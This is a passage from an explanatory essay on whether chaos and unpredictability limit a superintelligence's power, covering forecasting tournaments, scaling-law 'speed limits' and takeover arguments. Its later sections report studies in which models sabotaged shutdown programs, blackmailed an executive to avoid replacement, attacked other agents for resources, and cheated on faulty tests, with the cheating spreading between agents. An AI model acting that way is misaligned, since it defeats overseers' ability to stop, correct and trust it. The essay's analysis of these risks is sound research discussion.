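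Forecasting statistics instead of details doesn't always help, because even aggregates can be unpredictable. If chaos is *non-stationary*, the odds change unpredictably. For example, if the share of red pockets on a roulette wheel changed chaotically every night, yesterday's 10,000 spins wouldn't help predict how many of today's spins land on red. If chaos is *multistable*, the starting state determines which statistics the system settles into, as in Lorenz's intransitive systems.

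Heninger and Johnson think this may apply to people. Single neurons and small networks of them can behave chaotically, and errors in predicting them typically multiply in less than a second. A simulated copy of someone's brain would soon stop matching the original, so an AI couldn't find the perfect thing to say by trying thousands of sentences on the copy. But it could run an imperfect copy many times to estimate how likely the person was to agree, as weather forecasters do with an ensemble. Heninger and Johnson accept that this might work but suspect the odds could also shift chaotically. They also accept that much human behaviour is predictable, because some parts of the brain are not chaotic and others have steady statistics.

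### Does intelligence help less over long periods?

The computer scientists Barak and Edelman, in *AI will change the world, but won’t take it over*, apply a similar idea to planning:

1. The further ahead we look, the less a sophisticated forecast improves on a simple rule of thumb. Beyond some point it doesn't improve on it at all.
2. Intelligence is therefore most useful for work that someone can judge fairly soon, such as designing a bridge or writing software.
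3. Running a company or a country involves much longer periods and many unpredictable people. An AI engineer might far outperform a human one, while an AI chief executive would have little advantage.
4. An AI with long-term plans would also face people who had AI engineers and advisers of their own, so it probably couldn't dominate them.

Their evidence includes the scores of Swedish men on army entrance tests:

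| Occupation | Average score, in standard deviations above the mean |
|---|---|
| Doctors | 1.2 |
| Economists | 1.0 |
| Lawyers and judges | 0.9 |
| Heads of companies with 250 or more employees | 0.85 |
| Members of parliament | 0.7 |
| Mayors | 0.6 |
| Heads of companies with 25 to 249 employees | 0.6 |
| Heads of companies with 10 to 24 employees | 0.4 |

This is weak evidence. Among company heads, the score rises with company size, even though larger companies presumably need more long-term planning. AI Impacts suggests that boards and voters accept somewhat lower scores because leaders also need qualities such as charisma, which could explain the table instead. Small differences between people are also a poor guide to a mind far outside the human range.

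Heninger and Johnson also argue that unpredictability reduces the benefit of each further increase in intelligence, but not the skill needed to do as well as possible, because good rules of thumb can be very hard to find. They doubt that people with AI tools could compete with a superintelligence, since people do badly at many things that aren't inherently unpredictable.

Barak and Edelman's case is strongest against what they call "three-dimensional chess", strategies so elaborate that nobody can explain why each step helps. But a long-term goal doesn't require such a strategy. In their own example, an AI adviser suggests selling a product at a loss to gain market share, and managers can soon check whether the share has grown. An AI with a goal decades away could choose its own steps in the same way, measuring the result of each one.

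### Three replies

One common reply is that if chaos ruled out great achievements, it would have ruled out some that people have already made. We can't forecast next month's weather or each other's decisions, yet we have travelled to the Moon and survived winters in Antarctica. So the impossibility of some forecasts doesn't show, without further argument, that a superintelligence would be little more powerful than we are. This reply doesn't refute Heninger and Johnson, who claim only that some skills have ceilings.

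Another reply is that a good planner chooses plans that don't need impossible forecasts. Someone who sets a thermostat to 20 °C can predict tomorrow's room temperature without knowing when the heating will switch on. Frequent correction can keep errors small even in a chaotic system. Suppose an error doubles every day, and a controller can measure it to within one unit and cancel the measured amount. Daily corrections keep the error from ever exceeding 2 units, whereas after a single correction at the start it could reach 128 units within a week.

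This method requires constant access to the system, so it fails if somebody cuts off the controller's access. It is also less effective against opponents who make themselves unpredictable. For example, even the cleverest striker cannot outguess a goalkeeper who picks a side by tossing a coin.

Heninger and Johnson partly agree with this reply. They accept that engineers can often remove chaos, make it irrelevant or steer it, and that any planner has a reason to do so. For example, planned forests and cities tend to be simpler than those that grow without a plan. Reducing chaos may therefore be an instrumentally convergent goal. This is worrying because people are among the least predictable things an AI would have to deal with.

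The last reply is that chaos would protect us from a superintelligence only if people had already found most of the patterns useful for gaining power. Nobody has shown this, and it would be hard to show without also implying that human science is nearly finished. But nobody has shown that many such patterns remain, either.

### Easy calls and hard calls

In their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, the AI researchers Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares divide predictions into "easy calls" and "hard calls". Quirk's *Is It Cringe To Believe AI Will Kill Us All?* quotes their main examples. We don't know which numbers you will pick in a lottery or which will be drawn, but we can be almost certain that you won't win. Nobody can calculate where each molecule of an ice cube in hot water will go, but the ice will melt. In such cases, they write, "we know where almost all paths lead". They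 think it is an easy call that a superintelligence could defeat humanity, though predicting how it would do so is a hard one.

The two examples have support that the conclusion lacks. A lottery's rules determine its odds exactly. Ice contains an immense number of molecules, and people have seen it melt many times. Nobody has seen a superintelligence fight humanity, and no rule determines the odds of either side winning. Quirk similarly objects that the comparison with physics makes the conclusion seem as certain as a natural law.

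Yudkowsky and Soares also argue that an AI would have many possible routes to victory and would need only one. If there were twenty independent routes, each with a 10% chance of success, at least one would succeed 88% of the time. But the routes might not be independent. If people switched the AI off after its first failed attempt, it would never try the other nineteen, and its chance would be only 10%.

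Kraus (2025), in *The Case for AI Doom Rests on Three Unsettled Questions*, makes a similar point about the book's fictional AI, which gets past one obstacle after another. Better security at AI companies or biological laboratories might have stopped it, and the real world could also contain billions of other AI systems, some of them on our side. Yudkowsky and Soares expect those systems to side with each other rather than with us. This dispute is about how well people can control AI and has little to do with chaos.

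Even a well-founded easy call can be wrong in a single case. The book's example is Vesna Vulović, a flight attendant who survived when her plane broke apart in the air in 1972.

### The chess master

Yudkowsky made a related point years earlier. A weak chess player can predict that Garry Kasparov, the former world champion, will win, but can't predict his moves, because anyone who could would play as well as he does.

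He then imagined the weak player writing down, for every position, how likely Kasparov is to make each move, and a computer picking its moves at random with those probabilities. The player's forecast of the next move is the same against the computer as against Kasparov. Yet the player would beat the computer and lose to Kasparov, because the computer's surprising moves are mostly blunders, while Kasparov has reasons for his. So a skilled agent's moves can be as unpredictable as random ones, even though its success is far easier to predict than its moves.

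This is a good answer to the claim that we can't foresee an outcome without foreseeing the steps, but chess is an unusually favourable example. The rules never change, both players see the whole board, and nothing happens by chance. Barak and Edelman add that a chess program has few legal moves and can return to a position to try another one, whereas nobody can rerun a real decision. Both sides also start with equal pieces. A grandmaster who gives up the queen at the start can lose to a good amateur, and a new AI might start with far fewer resources than its opponents.

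Luck alone wouldn't remove the master's advantage, and it protects the weaker player mainly in a contest that happens once. Suppose a coin toss decided half of all games and the master won the rest. The master would have a 75% chance of winning a single game, but would be practically certain to win most of a hundred games.

### A test from forecasting tournaments

If people have already found most of the useful patterns in politics, AI shouldn't be able to forecast political events much better than they do. The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor predicted this in a 2025 essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute. They think that forecasts of events such as elections have a high "irreducible error", meaning error due to chance that no forecaster can remove, and that trained people, especially in teams, are already close to the best accuracy possible.

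Forecasters usually measure accuracy with the *Brier score*, the average squared difference between the forecast probability and the outcome (1 if the event happens, 0 if it doesn't). Lower scores are better. A 70% forecast scores 0.09 if the event happens and 0.49 if it doesn't, while always answering 50% scores 0.25.

ForecastBench is a continuing test that compares AI with "superforecasters", people with exceptional records in earlier tournaments. The Forecasting Research Institute's *LLMs Are Closing the Gap on Human Superforecasters* reported that superforecasters led the best AI by 0.017, or about a year of AI progress. The institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reported that by July 2026 several AI systems were statistically indistinguishable from superforecasters.

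Good Judgment, a company that employs superforecasters, objects in *Not So Fast* that the human scores date from 2024, when the forecasters worked mostly alone and rarely updated their answers. AI systems may also be copying prediction markets, where people bet on events and the prices serve as forecasts. One model's answers correlated at 0.994 with the prices it was given. *The Copier Line* (Dominus, 2026) found that none of the 527 forecasters on ForecastBench had reliably beaten the prices they were given, though correcting for so many tests makes this a strict standard.

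A tournament on the forecasting site Metaculus avoids the problem of old human scores, because professionals and AI systems answer the same questions each season. Wilson (2026), in *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results*, gives the average score of the ten best AI systems relative to the professionals, where zero would be a tie:

| Season | AI score relative to professionals |
|---|---|
| July–September 2024 | −11.3 |
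| October–December 2024 | −8.9 |
| January–March 2025 | −17.7 |
| April–June 2025 | −20.0 |
| Spring 2026 | −1.25 |
| Summer 2026 | −0.26 |

If the two teams were equally good, chance would produce a gap at least as large as the latest one about 94% of the time. Four of the ten professionals still beat every individual AI system. In *Tetlock Among the Machines*, de Neufville (2026) thinks language models are now close to the best people on political questions, a year after writing that they couldn't compete.

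The results so far fit Narayanan and Kapoor's prediction, since AI has caught up with trained forecasters without clearly passing them. But AI was far behind only a year earlier, and we would see the same results if it were about to pass them. A few more seasons should show whether AI's scores level off.

Some evidence suggests that forecasters haven't reached the limit. *AIA Forecaster* (2025) describes an AI system that was less accurate than market prices, but combining its forecasts with the prices was more accurate than using the prices alone, so the AI must have found something the market had missed. In *The AI Superforecasters Are Here*, Alexander (2026) reports a company founder's claim that an AI had turned $35 into $2 million in seven months of betting. This is much weaker evidence, because founders whose AI lost money have less reason to talk about it.

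People can beat the market too. Across 16 US Senate races in 2026, superforecasters had a Brier score of 0.086, better than the prediction market Polymarket's 0.101, according to Good Judgment's *Superforecasters Outscored Polymarket on the 2026 Senate Races* (2026). The scores assume a Democratic win in Alaska, where the race was undecided. The superforecasters gained in Iowa, Ohio and Michigan by giving the winning Democrats a better chance than the market did. A single national swing could explain all three results, so the 16 races are worth far fewer than 16 independent tests.

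How much chaos hinders an agent depends on its goal. For example, a limit on forecasting elections would matter mainly to an agent whose plan depended on who won.

### Four questions about each goal

Chaos should hinder a goal least if the goal depends on an aggregate, many separate contributions feed that aggregate, the pattern holds when somebody uses it, and the agent can repair a setback. The answers below are rough judgements:

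| Goal | Depends on an aggregate? | Many separate contributions? | Does the pattern hold when used? | Can the agent repair a setback? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Resources | Yes | Usually | Better in nature than in markets | Usually |
| Greater ability | Largely | Often | Mostly | Usually |
| Influence over a population | Yes | Yes | Partly | Sometimes |
| Influence over one decision-maker | No | No | Unclear | Sometimes |
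| Avoiding shutdown | Rarely | Rarely | Unclear | No |
| Preserving its goals | Unclear | Unclear | Unclear | Not by itself |

### Resources

Money and energy are totals, and an agent with reserves can survive a run of bad luck. The total is harder to forecast if most of it comes from a few ventures, but an agent can choose steadier sources.

Patterns in markets tend to weaken when people use them. AI Impacts calls markets "anti-inductive" because traders look for patterns and respond to them. Suppose an investor finds shares that are 1% too cheap, and every £1 million spent on them reduces that margin by a tenth of a percentage point. Investing £5 million would earn £25,000, but investing £10 million would earn nothing. Even a perfect forecaster would soon use up such an opportunity. By contrast, predicting a solar panel's output doesn't reduce the power it produces.

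Keeping a fortune also depends on more than predictable aggregates, because courts and governments must recognise the owner's claim, and a single ruling could take the fortune away. But chaos is only a minor obstacle to becoming rich for an agent that keeps to ordinary trade and stays within the law.

### Greater ability

An agent with more knowledge and better reasoning can usually pursue any goal more effectively. Barak and Edelman point to evidence for "scaling laws", by which an AI model's performance improves predictably with the total amount of data and computation used to train it. If these totals matter more than new designs, an agent can become more capable largely by acquiring resources. Setbacks are also easy to repair, since an AI developer can return to a saved copy of a model if a change makes it worse.

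New designs are harder to forecast because a few discoveries may account for most of the progress. Research that needs laboratories or human volunteers also takes time, however fast the researcher thinks. Kraus doubts that a superintelligence could quickly invent something like microscopic self-copying factories. The need for experiments would impose this limit even without chaos.

Greater ability is probably the goal that chaos hinders least, but chaos limits how useful the extra ability is. An agent that became a thousand times better at measuring the atmosphere could forecast the weather only somewhat further ahead.

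### Influence over people

Suppose a persuasive message raises each person's chance of supporting a proposal from 50% to 60%, and people decide independently. In a vote of 100,000 people, the proposal is practically certain to win. On a board of nine, it wins about 73% of the time. If one person decides, the chance is only 60%.

Heninger and Johnson's argument about brains matters most when a plan depends on particular people. It matters much less for plans that depend on large groups, because the persuasion experiments produced most of their effect without detailed knowledge of individuals. Even a plan that depends on one official might succeed if that official has strong and obvious motives, since chaotic neurons don't make every choice unpredictable.

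The experiments don't show how far such influence could go. Narayanan and Kapoor predict that AI won't be much better than trained people at persuading others to act against their own interests. They point out that many tests measure only stated beliefs, and that others involve a small cost, such as giving a £20 bonus to charity. Barak and Edelman are similarly sceptical, comparing the task to talking a dog out of a bone. That comparison is weak because a dog can't understand an argument or a bribe, but the sceptics are right that a change of opinion is poor evidence that someone would make a real sacrifice.

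People can also change their behaviour once they notice that an agent is trying to influence them. They may stop trusting the source, and that trust can be hard to win back. So although influence over a population is a coarse goal, it is less dependable than resources.

### Avoiding shutdown

Switching an AI off is a yes-or-no event that a few people may decide, so whether it happens may depend on fine details, as the exit of a single pinball does. An AI that is off also can't try again unless people restart it.

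An agent might still plan around the odds of being shut down. If the chance of shutdown is 2% each month, the agent has about a 30% chance of lasting five years. At 0.2% a month, it has about an 89% chance. An agent that could influence this monthly risk wouldn't need to know when a shutdown decision would come or who would make it. The risk could become more like an aggregate if thousands of organisations each ran their own copy and decided separately whether to shut it down. But a law or widely reported accident could affect all those decisions at once, and people could respond to any attempt to change the odds.

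Chaos is a more serious obstacle to staying switched on than to acquiring resources, but it doesn't favour either side. If nobody can predict whether an engineer will switch the AI off, neither the AI nor the public can count on the outcome they want. Being able to stop a system whenever they choose protects people more than chaos does, and it doesn't require them to forecast the system's behaviour.

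### Preserving its goals

An agent whose goals change will probably stop working towards the old ones, so it has a reason to prevent such changes. But nobody knows how coarse an AI's goals are. Kraus describes modern models as hundreds of billions of numbers that nobody can read line by line. Many different sets of numbers might produce the same goal, or a small change to a few numbers might produce a different one.

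Yudkowsky and Soares suspect that details matter a great deal, and they use ice cream as an example. Evolution shaped people to seek energy-rich food, but an observer millions of years ago could hardly have guessed that they would come to love something frozen and sweet that didn't exist yet. They argue that training might similarly give an AI goals that its makers didn't intend or foresee. Kraus replies that evolution had no engineers who could pause the process, test the results and make changes.

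An agent can sometimes achieve a goal that depends on fine detail. A computer can copy a file exactly, so an AI could preserve its goals by copying itself, without understanding how the numbers in the file produce them. If Heninger and Johnson are right, chaos makes it impossible to copy a brain this exactly.

However, an exact copy is no more capable than the original. To gain ability, an AI may need further training or a new design, and either could alter its goals. If each redesign had a 95% chance of keeping the goals intact, they would survive twenty redesigns only 36% of the time. Errors in successive redesigns may not cancel out, because each version starts from the one before. The AI also couldn't count on a later version to restore the original goals, since a version with new goals would have little reason to do so. An AI that cared about its present goals might therefore delay improving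 itself until it knew how to keep them intact.

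## Tests and measurements on AI systems

An AI that redesigned itself would have reason to predict what the new version would be like. Human developers face the same problem today. They can forecast one number about a new model much more accurately than they can forecast its abilities.

### The loss curve

A language model learns by predicting the next *token* (a word or piece of a word) in a huge body of text. The model's score for each token is −ln p, where p is the probability it gave to the token that came next. A probability of 50% gives a score of 0.69, and 90% gives 0.11. The average score over many tokens is the model's *loss*, and lower is better. *Perplexity* is e raised to the power of the loss, so either can be calculated from the other.

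In 2020 Jared Kaplan and colleagues found that loss falls along smooth curves as models, training data and computation grow. Ten times as much computation reduced the loss by about 11%, and some of the trends held over a range of more than ten-million-fold. In 2023 OpenAI reported that it had forecast GPT-4's final loss from models trained with at most a ten-thousandth of the computation.

Single abilities are harder to foresee, partly because many tasks require a long series of correct steps. If each step succeeds independently, a smooth improvement per step can look like a sudden jump:

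| Success rate on each step | Success on a 10-step task | Success on a 50-step task |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 35% | 0.5% |
| 95% | 60% | 8% |
| 99% | 90% | 61% |
| 99.9% | 99% | 95% |

Someone who knew the success rate per step could forecast the jump. But for most useful abilities, nobody knows in advance which steps are involved or how each step's success rate depends on the loss.

A recent example is *Perplexity and Intelligence* (2026), in which Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, published the company's own loss figures. According to overfeed.news' *OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (2026), the loss was about 0.99 for GPT-3.5, 0.91 for GPT-4, and 0.76 for a model that began to produce groundbreaking mathematics. If these are natural logarithms, the typical probability given to the right token rose from 37% to 40% and then to 47%. Nobody could have predicted the new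 mathematics from those percentages. Pachocki expects further transformative abilities at a loss of about 0.68 to 0.70, but he writes, "I don't know what those capabilities will be".

The curves also don't show when the loss will fall. They are predictions of Lorenz's second kind, because they relate the loss to a given amount of computation and data but don't forecast how much a company will use or what better methods it will find. Don't Worry About the Vase's *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (2026) notes that OpenAI's loss hardly changed between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, almost three years apart, and then fell quickly. The Oxford philosopher Toby Ord suspects that this pattern is partly an artefact of measurement. OpenAI acknowledges that it had only a small amount of text that was not in its models' training data.

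Combined scores on many tests are aggregates too, and their trends can also change. Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* reports that the best score on one such index grew almost twice as fast after April 2024 as before, so a straight line fitted to the earlier scores would have underestimated later ones by a growing margin.

Forecasts of scores on a single broad test can still come fairly close. In *Forecasting Frontier Language Model Agent Capabilities*, Pimpale, Højmark and colleagues (2025) compared six forecasting methods against past results. They predicted that the best AI agents would solve 87% of the 500 programming tasks in the SWE-bench Verified test by the start of 2026. The best published scores at that time were about 81%.

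### A speed limit for AI

Pachocki wanted to use loss to set limits as well as to forecast. He proposed that AI companies agree on "common limits", based on perplexity and other measurements, and cross each one only after getting better at understanding and monitoring AI. Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* that OpenAI's leaders Sam Altman and Greg Brockman then called for agreed limits on how intelligent AI may become, with safeguards required before each step up.

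Jared Kaplan, now Anthropic's chief science officer, replied for the company in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026). He calls loss "an excellent research tool" but sees three drawbacks in using it as a limit.

The first is that loss measures only *pretraining*, the stage in which a model learns to predict text. It leaves out *reinforcement learning*, the later stage that rewards a model for solving problems. The Chinese news report 凤凰网's *Anthropic回应AI限速设想* (2026) and Lorica (2026), in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit*, give Kaplan's figures for four OpenAI models:

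| Model | Pretraining loss | Combined ability score |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | about the same as o1 and o3 | 127 |
| o1 | about the same as GPT-4o | 142.5 |
| o3 | about the same as GPT-4o | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | lower than o3 | 137 |

A limit on loss would have stopped GPT-4.5 before o3, even though o3 is more capable. Models with the same loss can differ greatly in ability, so loss is an incomplete measure of it.

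In *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%*, Ivanov used perplexity and release date to predict the ability of 19 open-weight models released between January 2025 and July 2026. At a fixed perplexity, ability still rose by 6.9 points a year, compared with 13.3 points for the best open-weight models. If the result applies to the leading companies, a limit on perplexity could at most halve the speed of progress. Ivanov isn't sure it does, especially once a limit gives companies a reason to put all their effort into the stages of development that the limit doesn't cover.

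Kaplan's second objection is that companies could easily make a model's perplexity worse without making the model weaker. *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal* (Larsen, Lifland and Westover, 2026) gives the extreme case of a model that never writes the letter Z. It gives every Z a probability of zero, and since −ln 0 is infinite, its perplexity is infinite, yet it could be extremely capable. An auditor would catch that trick but might miss a subtler one. This is Goodhart's law again, because the curves were so regular while nobody had a reason to distort them, and a limit on perplexity would give companies a reason.

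Even honestly reported losses are hard to compare if models split text into tokens differently. Davidmanheim (2026), in *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but*, points out that Anthropic uses more tokens per word than OpenAI does. If two models predict a word equally well, each with a total loss of 2, but one splits the word into two tokens and the other into four, their losses per token are 1 and 0.5. A simple solution is to measure loss per character on a shared set of texts.

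The third objection is that a limit on pretraining would push companies towards reinforcement learning, which Kaplan thinks is more likely to produce unintended behaviour. Ord's *How Well Does Reinforcement Learning Scale?* gives a reason to doubt that companies could shift so easily. Ord estimates from OpenAI's published results that companies would need about ten thousand times as much reinforcement learning to match the gain from letting a model use a hundred times as much computation to answer. But Larsen and colleagues think today's pretrained models may already be good enough for later training to turn one into a superhuman AI researcher.

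Kaplan's figures are convincing evidence that loss alone is not enough. But Pachocki had proposed perplexity "and other measurements", and had listed progress outside pretraining as a problem, so they disagree less than it seems. Kaplan would also track models' overall ability after training, their ability to evade monitoring, and how much they speed up AI research. Larsen and colleagues support a limit on perplexity despite its flaws, though they warn that companies could save up better methods and advance very quickly if the limit ended.

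### Shutdown and scarce resources

Formal models imply that agents with many different goals would avoid shutdown and gather resources. Tests in 2025 found such behaviour in some AI models, but how often it appeared varied enormously. In one, the research group Palisade Research gave models a series of simple maths problems and warned them partway through that the computer was about to shut down. Some disabled the shutdown program and carried on working:

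| Model | Runs with sabotage, with an instruction to allow the shutdown | Runs with sabotage, without that instruction |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's o3 | 7 of 100 | 79 of 100 |
| Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0 of 100 | 9 of 100 |
| Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 0 of 100 | 3 of 100 |

Over 100 runs, chance typically moves a rate of 79% by only 4 percentage points. The rate is therefore quite predictable for a given model and set of instructions, but a single sentence in the instructions can change it by 72 points.

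Senthooran Rajamanoharan and Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind suspected that the models were confused about which instruction mattered more. When they told the models clearly that allowing the shutdown took priority over finishing the problems, the sabotage disappeared, including in o3. But confusion may not explain every case. In later tests of more models, Palisade found sabotage rates of up to 97% in some conditions. The models were also less likely to obey an instruction to allow shutdown when it was in the system prompt, the part of the input where developers normally put their most important rules.

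Anthropic tested models in a fictional company that planned to replace them. Claude Opus 4 and Gemini 2.5 Flash each blackmailed an executive in 96% of runs, and GPT-4.1 did so in 80%. Atsushi Masumori and Takashi Ikegami placed models in a simulated world where agents needed energy to survive. When energy was extremely scarce, the strongest models attacked other agents for it more than 80% of the time. The share of agents that followed an order to fetch a treasure fell from 100% to 33% when the path led through deadly poison.

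One objection is that these situations are artificial. Anthropic deliberately left its models few other options, and a model may simply continue the kind of story that the scenario resembles. The models may also suspect a test. Claude Opus 4 chose blackmail 55% of the time when it wrote that it thought the scenario was real, compared with 6.5% when it wrote that it was being tested. The two sets of runs may have differed in other ways, but the gap makes the objection less reassuring, because good behaviour in a test may not continue outside it.

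The tests can't show how a more capable system would behave, and they may become less informative as systems improve. Pachocki expects future models to be better at recognising evaluations. A short test also can't show whether a system has a goal it would pursue for months, as the theorems about power assume.

### Profit from a simulated business

Vending-Bench, published in 2025 by Andon Labs, comes closer to testing a long-term goal. A model starts with $500 and runs a vending machine for months of simulated time, ordering stock, setting prices and paying a daily fee of $2. Final wealth is an aggregate of hundreds of small sales, so one might expect it to vary little between runs.

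Over five runs, Claude 3.5 Sonnet ended with an average of $2,218, while the one human who tried the task ended with $844. But its worst run ended with $476, less than it had started with. Every model had some runs that went badly wrong. Models often assumed that an order had arrived when it hadn't. A model might then stop selling altogether instead of correcting the mistake, and in one run the model tried to report the daily fee to the FBI as a crime.

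A lasting mistake does so much damage because it affects every later day. Suppose a model has a 1% chance each day of making a mistake from which it never recovers. Its chance of avoiding such a mistake for 200 days is 13%, but if the daily risk is 0.1%, that chance rises to 82%. A modest improvement in reliability can therefore make the total much more predictable, provided that the model also learns to repair its mistakes.

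Later models earned far more. In a second version of the test, which lasts a simulated year, Claude Opus 4.6 averaged about $8,000 in early 2026. The spread between runs may not have shrunk as averages rose, and five runs are too few to measure it well. A more capable system might make fewer disastrous mistakes, but it might also take larger risks. The first version also had no rival businesses, which in a real market would respond to a successful strategy.

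### When agents copy each other

In *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, Vaid (2026) found that cheating can spread from one AI agent to another, so the errors of many unreliable agents may not cancel. Vaid gave agents programming problems with one faulty test that no correct program could pass. Vaid instructed them to report such a problem and forbade them to write code just to satisfy the test.

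In the largest experiment, Vaid built networks of 256 agents, each of which could see the latest code of six neighbours. Each network contained one agent planted to cheat and 64 planted to be honest. Of the other agents, 44% of those with a cheating neighbour cheated, compared with 2% of the rest. On one problem, the share of cheaters rose from 11% to 30% in three rounds when the honest agents stayed silent, but reached only 12% when they posted warnings.

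Taken alone, the gap between 44% and 2% could have causes other than copying, because Vaid did not randomly choose which agents had cheating neighbours in the later rounds. Some agents also began cheating independently. Only six of the 191 unplanted agents in each network could see the planted cheat at first, but about 21 cheated in the first round after it. In a separate experiment, Vaid found that seeing honest neighbours fail the test can also prompt cheating.

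Experiments that changed only what agents saw give stronger evidence of copying. Seeing one cheat marked "accepted" raised the share of agents that cheated from 9% to 86% for GPT-4.1 and from 17% to 58% for a newer OpenAI model, GPT-5.6 Terra. Even when an AI reviewer rejected 171 of 172 cheats, 34% of the agents that saw them still cheated.

On a second problem, all 3,055 submissions in the networks followed the rule. The choice of problem therefore acted as a common shock. Suppose that on half of all problems 30% of agents cheated, and on the other half none did. The correlation between any two agents on the same problem would then be about 0.18. By the formula for correlated parts, the share of cheaters among a million such agents would be no steadier than among six independent ones.

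Models differed too. Claude Opus 5.5 reported the faulty test in all 84 runs in which it saw an accepted cheat. For *Do AI Coding Agents Cheat on Tests?*, Mawer (2026) planted an approved cheat in a software project and ran Anthropic's Claude Code on it 200 times. Claude Code never copied the cheat, which suggests a true copying rate below about 1.5% in that setting, but it never removed the cheat either. The ranking of the models may not be stable, since Vaid cites another 2026 study in which an earlier Claude model copied cheats far more often than GPT-5.5 did.

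Agents would probably cheat less often on ordinary work than in these experiments, because an honest agent could never pass Vaid's faulty tests. The experiments also can't show whether more capable agents would cheat less or hide their cheating better.

Cheating has also spread among agents when nobody planted it. *DeepMind's agents cheated. Then other agents told on them* (Constantin, 2026) describes how Google DeepMind asked 100 agents running on Gemini 3.1 Pro to prove 71 mathematical conjectures. In about an hour, they honestly solved 37. Then one agent found a flaw in the program that checked the proofs, and its method entered a library that all the agents could read. Within 27 minutes, the agents had "solved" all the remaining problems. Only 14% of the agents cheated, and about a quarter objected, audited the work or refused to take part, but the total number of "solved" problems still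 depended on what one agent had found. DeepMind's case study covers a single run, so it can't show how often this would happen.
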